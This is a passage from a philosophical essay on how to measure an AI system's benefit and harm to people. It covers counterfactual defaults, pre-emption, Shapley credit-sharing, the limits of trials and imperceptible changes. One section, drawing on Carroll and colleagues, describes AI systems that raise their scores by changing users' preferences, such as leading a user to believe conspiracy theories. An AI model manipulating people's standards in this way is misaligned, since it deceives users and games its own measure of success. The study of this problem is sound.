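A developer would probably quote the top row, but that comparison counts the tax office's work as the assistant's. Comparing before and after can also make a helpful system look harmful. Suppose a patient with a worsening illness rates her life at 7 when her hospital starts using the medical scheduler and at 6 a year later. Without the scheduler, her appointments would have been later and her rating would have fallen to 4. The before-and-after figure is a loss of 1 point, although the scheduler left her 2 points better off than she would have been without it.

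The counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause, avoids both mistakes. It still requires a guess about what Ana would have done instead. If 30% of users like her would have gone to the help desk and the rest would have struggled on alone, the average saving is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.9 minutes a week. A town choosing between the assistant and more help-desk staff should instead compare those two directly.

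A system can also help people and still do less good than it could. Song and colleagues study "uplift", whose baseline is a person acting alone. They contrast it with "complementarity", a stricter standard that requires the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone. Suppose a clerk gives 70% of urgent patients the right appointment, the scheduler alone 85%, and the clerk using the scheduler 80%. The clerk has improved by 10 points, but more patients would get the right appointment if he stopped overruling the scheduler.

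### Benefit and harm against a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the comparison into a formula. They start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action benefits a person if she would have been worse off without it, and harms her if she would have been better off. Since "without it" is vague, they ask the user of the formula to name a default action. For a drug this might be a placebo, and for a careless doctor the standard treatment. If *u* is the person's utility after the action and *u\** is what it would have been under the default,

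benefit = max(0, u − u\*)

harm = max(0, u\* − u)

The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the change in expected utility, so the two figures give the net score and also show how large the benefit and the harm each are. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of those who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

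| | Patients who survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by it, but would have lived | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The two treatments have equal net scores, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. To account for this preference, Richens and colleagues subtract λ × harm from the utility, where λ expresses how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss an equal gain. With λ at 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7. They also used trial data to model the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and applied the method to it. In the model, a dose slightly lower than the one with the largest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

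Comparing with a default can also stop an AI system from treating ordinary bad luck as its own doing. In another of their examples, an investor puts $80 into shares with an expected return of $100, give or take $100, and asks an AI system to manage the investment. The system can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10. A system penalized for variation in returns never makes the trade, and may shrink or cancel the investment. A system penalized for causing losses relative to leaving the money alone never lowers her expected return.

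Whether a change counts as harm depends on the default, however. Suppose the developer withdraws the free bill checker that would have found Chen's $300. This harms Chen if the default is that the service continues, but if the default is no AI, the developer has only stopped benefiting him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make the same point about tipping. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one, even though the causes and effects are the same.

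Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when some alternative would have led to a better one. They argue that default actions fail when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the doctor's action with itself and finds no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient has "no treatment" in mind as the default.

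In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add that the default can be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift counts as a harm, a more expensive one as a benefit, and anything in between as neither. Similarly, if people expect paperwork software to save them between 5 and 15 minutes a week, Ana's 20 minutes count as a benefit of only 5. An update that raised someone's saving from 8 minutes to 12 would not count at all. A metric that counts changes "no matter how small" therefore can't use a range, though a range may describe how people talk about generosity.

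### When another cause was waiting

Suppose the assistant claims Chen's $300 refund on Monday, when his bank's software would otherwise have claimed it on Tuesday. The assistant did get him the money, but its counterfactual effect is practically zero because he would have received the same amount a day later without it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this pattern pre-emption, in which two causes could each have produced the outcome but one does so and stops the other.

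The counterfactual account seems plainly wrong about some harms of this kind. If a thief steals your golf clubs a moment before another thief would have, you are no worse off than you would have been without the first thief, so on this account he did you no harm.

Beckers and colleagues repair this with a definition of "actual cause" from Halpern's earlier work. Applied to Chen, it works as follows.

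1. Record what happened. The assistant made a claim, the bank's software did not, and Chen got $300.
2. Hold fixed the fact that the bank's software made no claim.
3. Take away the assistant. Chen now gets nothing, so the assistant caused the refund.

Richens and colleagues reach the same result by counting only the direct path from the assistant to Chen and ignoring the path through the bank's software. Under both repairs, the first thief also did harm. The repairs give different answers in harder cases, such as one Richens and colleagues describe in which an officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier. One sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed him under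 the definition by Beckers and colleagues.

That verdict looks wrong, but the alternative also has a weakness. Beckers and colleagues complain that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths, which leaves the analyst free to pick the answer. Richens and colleagues accept that the choice takes judgement. They describe a thief who steals $1 from a man and thereby stops a rival from taking $2, and a marksman who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Although the two cases have the same causal structure, Richens and colleagues count the theft as harmful because they consider only its direct effect, but don't count the shooting as harmful because they include the torture it prevented.

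The comparison also depends on which alternatives are included. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a stationary car, and injures its driver. The manufacturer says the only other option was a worse crash. The driver says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered around the obstacle. If alerting him counts as an alternative, and he is right that he would have avoided the obstacle, the car left him worse off than it needed to.

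These disagreements change the calculated rates of harm. Richens and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 0% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 10%, while Beckers and colleagues get 16% and 20%. The 16% are patients who die after Treatment 1 but whom Treatment 2 would have cured. Beckers and colleagues count every death after Treatment 2 as harm because the treatment killed the patient before the disease could. They add that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who never treats anyone causes no harm, which seems a poor standard for medicine.

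For a metric of benefit, the plain counterfactual effect is still the better guide to action. If the bank's software would have found the refund a day later anyway, a town that buys Chen the assistant gets him his $300 one day sooner. The repairs help identify who caused an outcome, which matters more for blame and payment.

### When the system changes the standard

As Ben's case showed, the assistant can turn a loss into a gain by changing the weights he uses to judge it. Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without the assistant, we would still have to decide which weights to use.

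Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem using the example of a user who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his original standard, but +100 by the standard he has once he believes them. Suppose the system shows him one in each of ten rounds, and he believes them after the first. By his original standard, the total is −1,000. If each round is scored by what he wants at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system built to maximise that score would lead him to believe them.

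Always using the original standard would protect this user, but it would trap someone who already believed in conspiracy theories when he signed up, because the best policy would be to keep supplying them. A therapy chatbot would keep encouraging unhealthy thinking because the client endorsed it at the start. Using the final standard has the opposite fault. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up happy with fast food.

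They compare eight rules of this kind. Each one either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. They also point out that no one can tell good influence from bad by the numbers alone. The same −100 and +100 could describe a tutor who gets a reluctant student to love algebra.

One cautious option is to count a change as a benefit only if it is a benefit by every standard the person might come to hold. Ben's year would then stay unranked, just as it did when people disagreed about the weights. The student's new love of algebra would also be unranked, which is a real drawback of the rule. But a metric that every AI system applies needs protection against systems that raise their scores by changing the standards people judge by. Measuring human power avoids the question because it doesn't depend on what people actually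 want, though a gain in power also needs a baseline.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose Chen's refund needs two AI systems. The assistant spots the overcharge, and the electricity company's claims software approves the payment. If either system were missing, he would have got nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of $300. A government that added up the benefits claimed by both developers would report $600 of benefit from a $300 refund.

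Suppose instead that the assistant and the bank's software claim the refund at the same moment, and either claim would have been enough. Removing either system alone changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, and the official total is $0 even though Chen has $300. Under the definition of actual cause, the two systems together are the cause and each is part of it, but the definition doesn't determine how large each part is.

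The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit in 1953. It gives each system the amount it adds when the systems are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order | Both needed: assistant | Both needed: other system | Either enough: assistant | Either enough: other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant first | $0 | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| Other system first | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
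| Average | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 |

The shares add up to the total, so none of the refund is counted twice or left out. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that does this and also gives equal shares to contributors who always add the same amount, gives nothing to those who never add anything, and lets people add up shares from separate projects. Shares can be unequal. If the assistant is essential but either of two claims programs could approve the refund, the assistant gets $200 and each program gets $50.

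The Shapley value is a poor guide to which systems to keep. Switching off the assistant costs Chen $300 if both systems are necessary and nothing if either is enough, but the assistant's Shapley share is $150 in both cases. Someone deciding whether to run the assistant needs its counterfactual effect, although adding up the benefit of every AI system in a country does require shares that don't overlap.

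The shares also depend on which contributors are counted. If Chen has to sign the claim and his signature counts as a contribution, each of the three gets $100. A developer could exploit this by presenting the assistant as two products, one that spots overcharges and one that writes the letters. If the signature isn't counted and both products are necessary, the developer's share would rise from $150 to $200. Calculating the shares also requires knowing what every combination of systems would have achieved. Twenty systems have more than a million combinations, and each needs a baseline.

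### What a trial can and can't reveal

Nobody can observe what would have happened to Chen without the assistant, so a trial compares groups instead. Suppose the developer gives the assistant to people chosen at random, and 60% of them complete a difficult benefits claim within a month. In the control group, 50% do. Because chance decided who got the assistant, the 10-point difference is good evidence of its average effect.

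It is much weaker evidence about how many people the assistant helped. Both columns of this table would produce exactly the same trial results.

| Of every 100 people | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed only with the assistant | 10 | 50 |
| Succeed only without it | 0 | 40 |
| Succeed either way | 50 | 10 |
| Fail either way | 40 | 0 |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the data are consistent with these extremes and everything between them. The share harmed can't exceed the 50% who would have succeeded alone, or the 40% who fail with the assistant, so it is at most 40%. The share who benefited is always 10 points higher, so it lies between 10% and 50%. A larger trial would measure the 60% and the 50% more precisely, but even an infinite one would not narrow this range.

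Knowing more about the people can narrow the range. Suppose half of them use computers regularly, and the assistant raises their success rate from 80% to 100%. The other half succeed 20% of the time with or without it. The overall success rates are still 50% without the assistant and 60% with it. But no regular computer user failed with the assistant, so it harmed none of them. Among the others, it could have harmed at most the 20% who would have succeeded alone. The share harmed overall is now between 0% and 10%, and the share who benefited is between 10% and 20%. Kallus shows that the range shrinks to a single figure only when, in every such group, everyone has the same result with the assistant or everyone has the same result without it.

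A developer might want similar bounds before releasing a tool. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares the decisions that experts made on their own with those they would have made using the tool. Under certain assumptions, existing records are enough to estimate or at least bound the average harm.

A plain sum of benefits survives this problem, because it needs only the two averages. So does a total that gives more weight to the worse off, since one can calculate it for each group and compare. The harm-averse score does not survive. *Quantifying Harm* describes a dispute in medicine about exactly this. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend giving a treatment whenever its average effect is positive, while Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want harm to weigh more than benefit. One way to express their view is to treat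 only if

share who benefit > (1 + λ) × share harmed

In the "fewest harmed" column the assistant passes for any λ. In the other column it passes only if λ is below 0.25, since 50 must exceed 40 × (1 + λ). Anyone who thinks causing a failure is at least a quarter worse than missing a success can't tell from this trial whether to release the assistant.

Ana could run a small trial on herself by using the assistant every other month and timing her paperwork throughout. This works reasonably well for measuring time, since each month starts afresh. It wouldn't work for Ben's friendships, because if he lost friends one month, he couldn't simply get them back the next.

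### People outside the trial

Comparing the two groups also assumes that the assistant doesn't affect the people who do without it. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) states the usual assumption as "no interference between units", and Kallus relies on it too. This is often reasonable for form-filling, but not when people compete. Suppose a town has 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies, and half of the job seekers get an AI system that improves applications. If 60 of the users and 40 of the others find work, a trial would show a gain of 20 percentage points, even though employers hired as many people as they would have anyway.

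In 2013, the economists Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and their co-authors published an experiment designed to detect this. They studied a French programme that gave intensive help to educated young people who had been out of work for at least six months. They randomly assigned each of 235 areas a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly picked the individuals. Job seekers in the 0% areas had no competitors in the programme, so the researchers could use them as a control group to check whether people without help did worse in areas where others received it.

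After eight months, job seekers who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of other eligible job seekers, especially where jobs were scarce. Overall, the programme seems to have had very little net benefit. An ordinary trial in a single area would have missed most of this and overestimated the programme's benefit.

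A metric of benefit to humans must therefore include everyone the system affects among the *n* people in the sum, whether or not they use it. That includes Ben's friends, who see less of him, and the owners or customers of the electricity company, who are $300 poorer because of Chen's refund. Chen had a right to the money, but the sum still counts that $300 loss because it includes only changes in welfare.

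### How long to keep counting

Randomisation guarantees similar groups only at the start. Suppose 100 job seekers get an AI system and 100 don't, and in each group 50 are easy to place and 50 are hard to place. In the first month, 40 of the easy-to-place people find work in the group with the system, but only 20 do in the control group. Nobody who is hard to place finds work in either month. In the second month the system has no effect, and each easy-to-place person still looking has a 40% chance of finding work. Among users, 4 of the remaining 60 find work, or about 7%, compared with 12 of 80, or 15%, in the control group. The system now looks harmful only because its early success removed more of the easy-to-place people from the group using it.

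*Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* (Vikström, Ridder and Weidner, 2017) shows that this problem is general. When people leave the two groups at different rates, a randomised trial can identify the average effect on the chance of leaving for the initial period only. For later periods, the paper derives bounds on the effect. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting everyone who started, including those who have found work, but then has to keep track of them all.

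Whether the result is a benefit can also depend on the length of the follow-up. Suppose the assistant raises Ben's life satisfaction by 0.2 in its first year by relieving his loneliness, then lowers it by 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third as his friends drift away. The total is +0.2 WELLBYs after one year, +0.1 after two, and −0.2 after three. The criterion sets no time limit, so in principle the count continues for as long as the assistant affects anyone.

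In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this makes the total unknowable. Small acts affect who meets whom and when, and so which children are born, and those children affect others in turn. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Hitler. If the assistant gets Ana out of the house 20 minutes earlier, that may also change who exists a few centuries from now. Her saved minutes are tiny compared with such effects, and nobody can tell whether those effects are good or bad overall.

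Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that we can often set such effects aside. Leaving the house earlier might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving later, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The unforeseeable effects then have an expected value of zero, so the comparison depends only on Ana's 20 minutes. Lenman had doubted that we may treat unknown possibilities as equally likely, since the answer can depend on how we divide them up. Greaves accepts that a general rule of this kind leads to contradictions, but argues that some restricted version must be right for cases as symmetrical as this one. That seems correct, since otherwise we would have no reason to prefer helping a stranger to hurting him.

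Her reply doesn't cover cases where we have real but conflicting reasons to expect large effects in both directions, which she calls complex cluelessness. AI tutors might produce a generation that learns more, or one that never learns to work alone. Suppose the foreseeable benefit of a tutor is 10,000 WELLBYs, and its long-run effect is either a gain or a loss of 1,000,000. If *p* is the probability of the gain, the expected total is

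10,000 + (2p − 1) × 1,000,000

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.495. If reasonable people can defend any value from 0.4 to 0.6, the total lies somewhere between −190,000 and +210,000, and the tutor and no tutor stay unranked. A developer could publish a score for the first five years and get a definite figure, but a loss of 1,000,000 WELLBYs in the sixth year would then count for nothing.

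## Whether a change too small to notice counts

If the developer's total comes from a gain of 0.01 points for every user, it may consist of changes that nobody noticed, even over a short period. Suppose a user can tell apart about 50 levels of satisfaction between 0 and 10. Each level then covers 0.2 points, so a gain of 0.01 is a twentieth of the smallest improvement she could notice. If an improvement has to be noticeable to count as a benefit, the developer has produced no benefit.

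### Small changes in the world

A small change in Ana's circumstances is different from a small change in how her life feels. Suppose an update delays her by one second whenever she leaves the house to catch a bus. She will never notice the delay, but it could still count on most theories of welfare. Desire theorists think Chen benefits from a $300 refund in an account he never checks, and they could say the same of a one-cent refund. Kagan (2011) accepts that the parts of well-being that go beyond experience can plausibly come in imperceptible amounts.

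Hedonists also have reason to care about unnoticed changes in the world, since these can cause very noticeable feelings later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example of a dose of radiation that nobody detects but that gives someone a fatal cancer many years afterwards.

A tiny change can also have a small chance of a large effect. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken ordered. Ana's delay works the same way. If buses leave every ten minutes and she arrives at a random time, a one-second delay has a 1 in 600 chance of making her miss a bus and wait 600 seconds for the next, so she loses one second on average.

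This reasoning fails when people know that they are far from the point where something changes. *Collective Harm and the Inefficacy Problem*, a survey by the philosopher Julia Nefsky, raises this doubt, and *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) summarises it. Someone who knows how much slack the chicken supply has may be able to tell that her purchase almost certainly won't trigger an order. Similarly, if Ana always reaches the stop three minutes early, her expected loss is close to zero. Among a million users, though, some will reach the stop with no time to spare, so the total loss is unlikely to be zero.

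### Just noticeable differences

A small change in how someone feels is harder to assess, because it seems to consist only of what the person feels. In psychology, a just noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can detect. People sometimes notice a change near this limit and sometimes miss it, so experimenters usually define the just noticeable difference as the change people detect a fixed share of the time, such as 75%.

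Changes too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. In *Is It Impossible to Relieve Suffering?*, Almeida and Bernstein imagine a machine that gives one victim three increments of pain, a second six and a third nine. Nobody could feel the difference between three and six, or between six and nine, but nine is noticeably worse than three, so "feels the same as" is not transitive.

In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described this pattern with what he called a semiorder. In its simplest form, every state *x* has a number u(x), and a person notices that *x* is better than *y* only if

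u(x) > u(y) + δ

where δ is a fixed threshold. For the pain machine, a threshold of five increments gives the right pattern, since a gap of three is too small to notice and a gap of six is not. "Noticeably better than" is still transitive on this model, because two gaps that each exceed δ add up to one that exceeds 2δ. Trouble starts only when someone treats "no noticeable difference" as "no difference".

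Suppose a developer releases 1,000 updates, each of which makes its assistant two milliseconds slower, and after each one asks users to compare the new version with the last. Nobody reports a change, so the developer records zero effect for each update, even though the assistant ends up two seconds slower, which everybody notices.

### One unit for everyone's feelings

The economists Francis Edgeworth (1881) and Yew-Kwang Ng (1975) proposed the just noticeable difference in pleasure as the unit of welfare for everyone. A gain of one unit would then count the same whoever received it, which would answer Luce and Raiffa's complaint that no "outside thing" exists for comparing people.

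Ng derived the equal weights from the seemingly mild condition that society should accept a change if at least half of its members prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. Suppose an update raises Ana's welfare by one noticeable step and lowers Ben's by 0.99 of a step. Ana prefers the update and Ben can't tell that he has lost anything, so society should accept it. If a step is worth *a* for Ana and *b* for Ben, then *a* must be greater than 0.99*b*. Swapping their roles shows that *b* must be greater than 0.99*a*. The same argument works for any loss smaller than a full step, so *a* and *b* must be equal.

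The usual objection to counting noticeable differences is that sensitive people count for more. If Ana can tell apart 100 levels between her worst feeling and her best, and Ben only 20, a treatment that moves each of them a tenth of the way up is worth 10 units for Ana and 2 for Ben. Robbins's Brahmin, who claimed to be capable of ten times as much happiness as an untouchable, would only have to show that he can distinguish ten times as many levels of it. Edgeworth was willing to accept this sort of conclusion and thought that people with a greater capacity for happiness should have more of the means to it. But people who can distinguish more feelings don't necessarily feel them more strongly. A wine taster can distinguish far more wines than her guests but may enjoy a glass no more than they do.

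Ng's condition is also a problem because it lets society disregard a loss that Ben can't notice, even though the same loss could happen to him a hundred times.

### Drops of water and harmless torturers

Parfit argued that ignoring imperceptible effects is a mistake when they reach enough people. In his example, a thousand wounded men lie in a desert with painful thirst, and a thousand altruists each have a pint of water. Any water they pour into a cart will be shared equally among the men, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred altruists have contributed, someone could argue that the others needn't bother, because no man would notice the difference one more pint makes.

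1. A man's thirst cannot become less bad unless he could notice the difference.
2. No man who is getting at least a tenth of a pint could notice an extra thousandth.
3. So his thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000.
4. "At least as bad as" is transitive.
5. Therefore a man who drinks a whole pint is at least as badly off as one who drinks a tenth of a pint.

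The conclusion is absurd, so at least one of the premises is false. Parfit prefers to reject the first and accept that pain can become imperceptibly better or worse.

Changes too small to notice can also add up to serious harm. In one of Parfit's cases, as the New Statesman (2025) retells it, a thousand torturers each have a victim who is already in mild pain, and each turns the switch on their victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end every victim is in agony. In a variation Parfit called the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

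*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) shows that four plausible claims conflict in such cases: (1) an action is wrong only because of its own effects; (2) those effects must include harm that somebody feels; (3) the actions of a thousand torturers can together cause severe pain although none of them changes what the victim feels; and (4) each of those actions is wrong. A hedonist metric scores each action separately and counts only feelings, so its defender must either show that some of the torturers' actions do change what the victim feels or accept a score of zero for every torturer.

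For readers who can't believe in imperceptible pain, Parfit also argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Spiekermann reports an objection from Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka. Parfit says that the thousand altruists in his example benefit the men most if they all contribute their pints of water. But if one pint makes no difference, 999 pints must be just as good as a thousand, and 998 just as good as 999. Parfit's argument seems sensible as an account of blame, but a metric needs a score for each AI system's own action, and the combined effect of a thousand systems doesn't provide one.

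### Whether some step must make a difference

The puzzle also arises for a single person. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between adjacent settings. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Each turn seems worth taking. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. Quinn thought the man's preference at each step was natural, even though his preferences as a whole are circular.

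Kagan replies that no such dial could exist. Suppose we ask the man at each setting whether he is in pain. At 0 he says no and at 1,000 he says yes, so his answer must change somewhere. If every setting felt just like the one before, he would still be saying no at 1,000. The change could be slight, such as a first moment of hesitation, and he might miss it when comparing two settings directly. For example, 66 and 67 could seem the same side by side, even though 66 feels the same as 0 and 67 doesn't.

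Nefsky objected in 2011 that Kagan had moved too quickly past an old paradox. Someone naming the colours in a row of patches that runs from red to orange has to stop saying "red" at some point, even if each patch looks the same as its neighbour. His change of word may show only that he had to switch somewhere. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr finds problems with two variants of Kagan's argument. One assumes that "cannot perceive the difference between" is transitive, and the other assumes that a comparison with some third setting will always reveal a difference.

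These objections weaken Kagan's claim to have proved that the case is impossible, but they don't show that an unnoticed step is harmless. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, give a good reason to think that some are harmful, and Voorhoeve and Binmore work it out with numbers in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*. How a person feels at a given setting varies from moment to moment, so if she records it many times, each setting has a distribution of reports.

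| | Setting 10 | Setting 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money received so far | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Chance of no discomfort at a given moment | 82% | 81% |
| Chance of slight discomfort at a given moment | 18% | 19% |

She could hardly notice this change by turning the dial back and forth, but a long enough record would show it. She is now deciding whether to accept one percentage point more slight discomfort for $10,000, so she can sensibly take the money for a while and stop before the pain becomes too much. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that people in Quinn's position go wrong because they treat 82% and 81% as the same while treating $100,000 and $110,000 as different. This saves effort in an ordinary choice, but repeating it a thousand times leads to disaster.

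Voorhoeve and Binmore also deny that there is a fixed threshold below which changes never register. They compare the person with a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage don't change the reading, but if someone keeps adding them, one will eventually move it from 0 to 1.

Life satisfaction surveys work much like this meter because people answer in whole points. Suppose the true satisfaction of the assistant's users is spread evenly along the scale and everyone gains 0.01. About one user in a hundred will cross the line between two answers and answer one point higher, so the average answer will rise by 0.01. Similarly, if every user becomes one percentage point likelier to have a day they would rate 7 instead of 6, then 10,000 more of them will answer 7 on any given day. Nobody notices a trend in their own life, but a day rated 7 feels better than a day rated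 6, so even a hedonist can accept the developer's 0.01.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on what people report. He imagines a machine with power levels from 0, which causes no discomfort, to 1,000, which causes horrible discomfort. Suppose a fair lottery with 1,000 numbers decides which level a victim gets. The first ticket assigns the numbers levels 0 to 999, and the second assigns each number a level one higher, from 1 to 1,000. If one extra level never makes anyone worse off, swapping the first ticket for the second is harmless whichever number comes up. But the only real difference between the tickets is that the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort, while the first has the same chance of no discomfort. The second ticket is plainly worse, so at least some of the unnoticeable steps must do harm.

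Zach Barnett's "staircase argument", which Elga adapted, replaces the lottery numbers with people. Suppose 1,000 users of the assistant have discomfort levels of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999, and an update raises everyone by one level without anyone noticing. The levels now run from 1 to 1,000, just as they would if an update had moved one user from 0 to 1,000 and left the other 999 the same. Some philosophers dispute the principles about groups that this argument needs. But any metric that treats people alike has to give these two updates the same score, so it can't score the unnoticed one at zero.

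### Trivial benefits against a large harm

If unnoticeable gains count and we add them up, enough of them will outweigh any finite harm. Probably the best-known counterexample is T. M. Scanlon's, from 1998. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, while waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for another hour. Most people think the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. If each viewer's lost enjoyment is a millionth as bad as Jones's hour of pain, a plain sum favours leaving him there once the audience exceeds a million. Giving more weight to the worse off raises that number, but with any finite weight, the losses of a large enough audience would still outweigh his pain.

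The assistant's figures allow an even more uncomfortable example. Suppose a version of it raises the life satisfaction of a million users by 0.01 points for a year and also causes 41 deaths, perhaps through bad advice about medicines. If each of the dead would have lived another 40 years at 7, and the zero point is 1, each death costs 6 × 40 = 240 WELLBYs. The total is

10,000 − 41 × 240 = +160

so the metric records a net benefit. Hardly anyone would approve this version, because no user is noticeably better off and 41 people are dead.

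In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that people who reject such sums must accept something worse. Nobody believes that one mildly sprained ankle is worse than mild headaches for billions of people, so enough headaches must outweigh a sprain. By the same reasoning, enough sprains outweigh a broken ankle, and after several more steps, enough mutilations outweigh a death. If "better than" is transitive, some number of headaches is therefore worse than a death. Someone could reject the last step by holding that one death is worse than any number of mutilations, but Norcross asks whether anyone really believes that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

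The alternative is to give up transitivity. Norcross illustrates this with a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever he picks, another option is better. A numerical metric can't represent this circular ranking, because if one number is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, the first must be larger than the third.

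Another reply is that the intuition itself may be unreliable. The philosopher Theron Pummer discusses "Large Number Sceptics", who doubt that anyone can weigh two years of torture against billions of brief, mild pains. Most people have a feel for numbers below 1,000 or so, but not for billions. This may explain some of the resistance to Norcross's headache example, but it is less convincing for 41 deaths among a million users, since regulators quite often have to make judgements on that scale.

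Norcross's example of speed limits is more helpful. Raising a limit can be right even if it leads to a few more deaths, because it makes driving a little more convenient for many people. The assistant also looks more acceptable if nobody can predict who will die and every user faces the same risk. Each user then has a 41 in a million chance of losing 240 WELLBYs, an expected loss of 0.00984, in return for a gain of 0.01. People accept roughly this kind of risk when they drive to a shop. But if the developer knows that the victims will be people with a particular heart condition, the assistant is very bad for those people on balance, even though the plain sum is still +160.

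### Limited aggregation

Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise in 2014, usually called limited aggregation. It adds up people's claims to help, but counts a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. A viewer's enjoyment is too weak a claim to count against Jones's agony, so the station should rescue him. If the choice were between treating one person's broken leg and treating ten people with injuries nearly as bad, all the claims would count and treating the ten would be right.

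For example, suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as large as the strongest competing claim, and an AI system that allocates medical help can treat only one of three groups.

| Group | People | WELLBYs each person would gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 240 | 240 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| C | 100 | 4 | 400 |

In a choice between A and B, the claims in B are relevant because 30 is more than a tenth of 240, and B wins by 300 to 240. Between B and C, the claims in C are relevant because 4 is more than a tenth of 30, and C wins by 400 to 300. But between A and C, the claims in C are irrelevant because 4 is less than a tenth of 240, so A wins. So B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

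When all three groups need help, the system can still choose B, because the single patient in A makes the claims in C irrelevant. But if that patient then gets treatment elsewhere, the system must switch to C, although nothing has changed for B or C. Voorhoeve thinks this dependence on the other options is justified, because A's claim affects which of the other claims are relevant.

A stranger result follows if we compare B with C and add to each group one patient who would gain 240. The two new claims are equal, so they ought to cancel out, but each becomes the strongest competing claim for the other group. The claims of 4 then no longer count, while those of 30 still do, so B now wins by 540 to 240.

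Limited aggregation matches most people's judgements about Jones and about the 41 deaths, and it may be a good rule for a hospital or a television station. It can't provide a common metric, because whether a gain of 4 WELLBYs counts depends on who else needs help. Two AI systems could give the same treatment to the same patient and get different scores for it.

### What "no matter how small" does

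The phrase removes every cut-off from the criterion, including any requirement that people notice the change or care about it. Health researchers often exclude changes too small for people to care about, and a developer might reasonably want a similar cut-off to keep noise out of the score. But a cut-off can hide small harms that add up. Suppose the metric ignores changes below 0.05 points, and ten AI products from ten firms each lower Ben's life satisfaction by 0.04. Every firm reports zero harm, although Ben has lost 0.4 points. The firms are like Parfit's torturers, and a metric meant for every AI system should be able to detect their combined harm.

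Keeping the phrase makes it even more important to read the criterion as a net amount, because almost any action would pass under the yes-or-no reading. If each of a million users independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of benefiting, about 100 will benefit, and the chance that nobody does is around 1 in 10⁴³. For the same reason, almost every action would break a rule against making anyone even slightly worse off.

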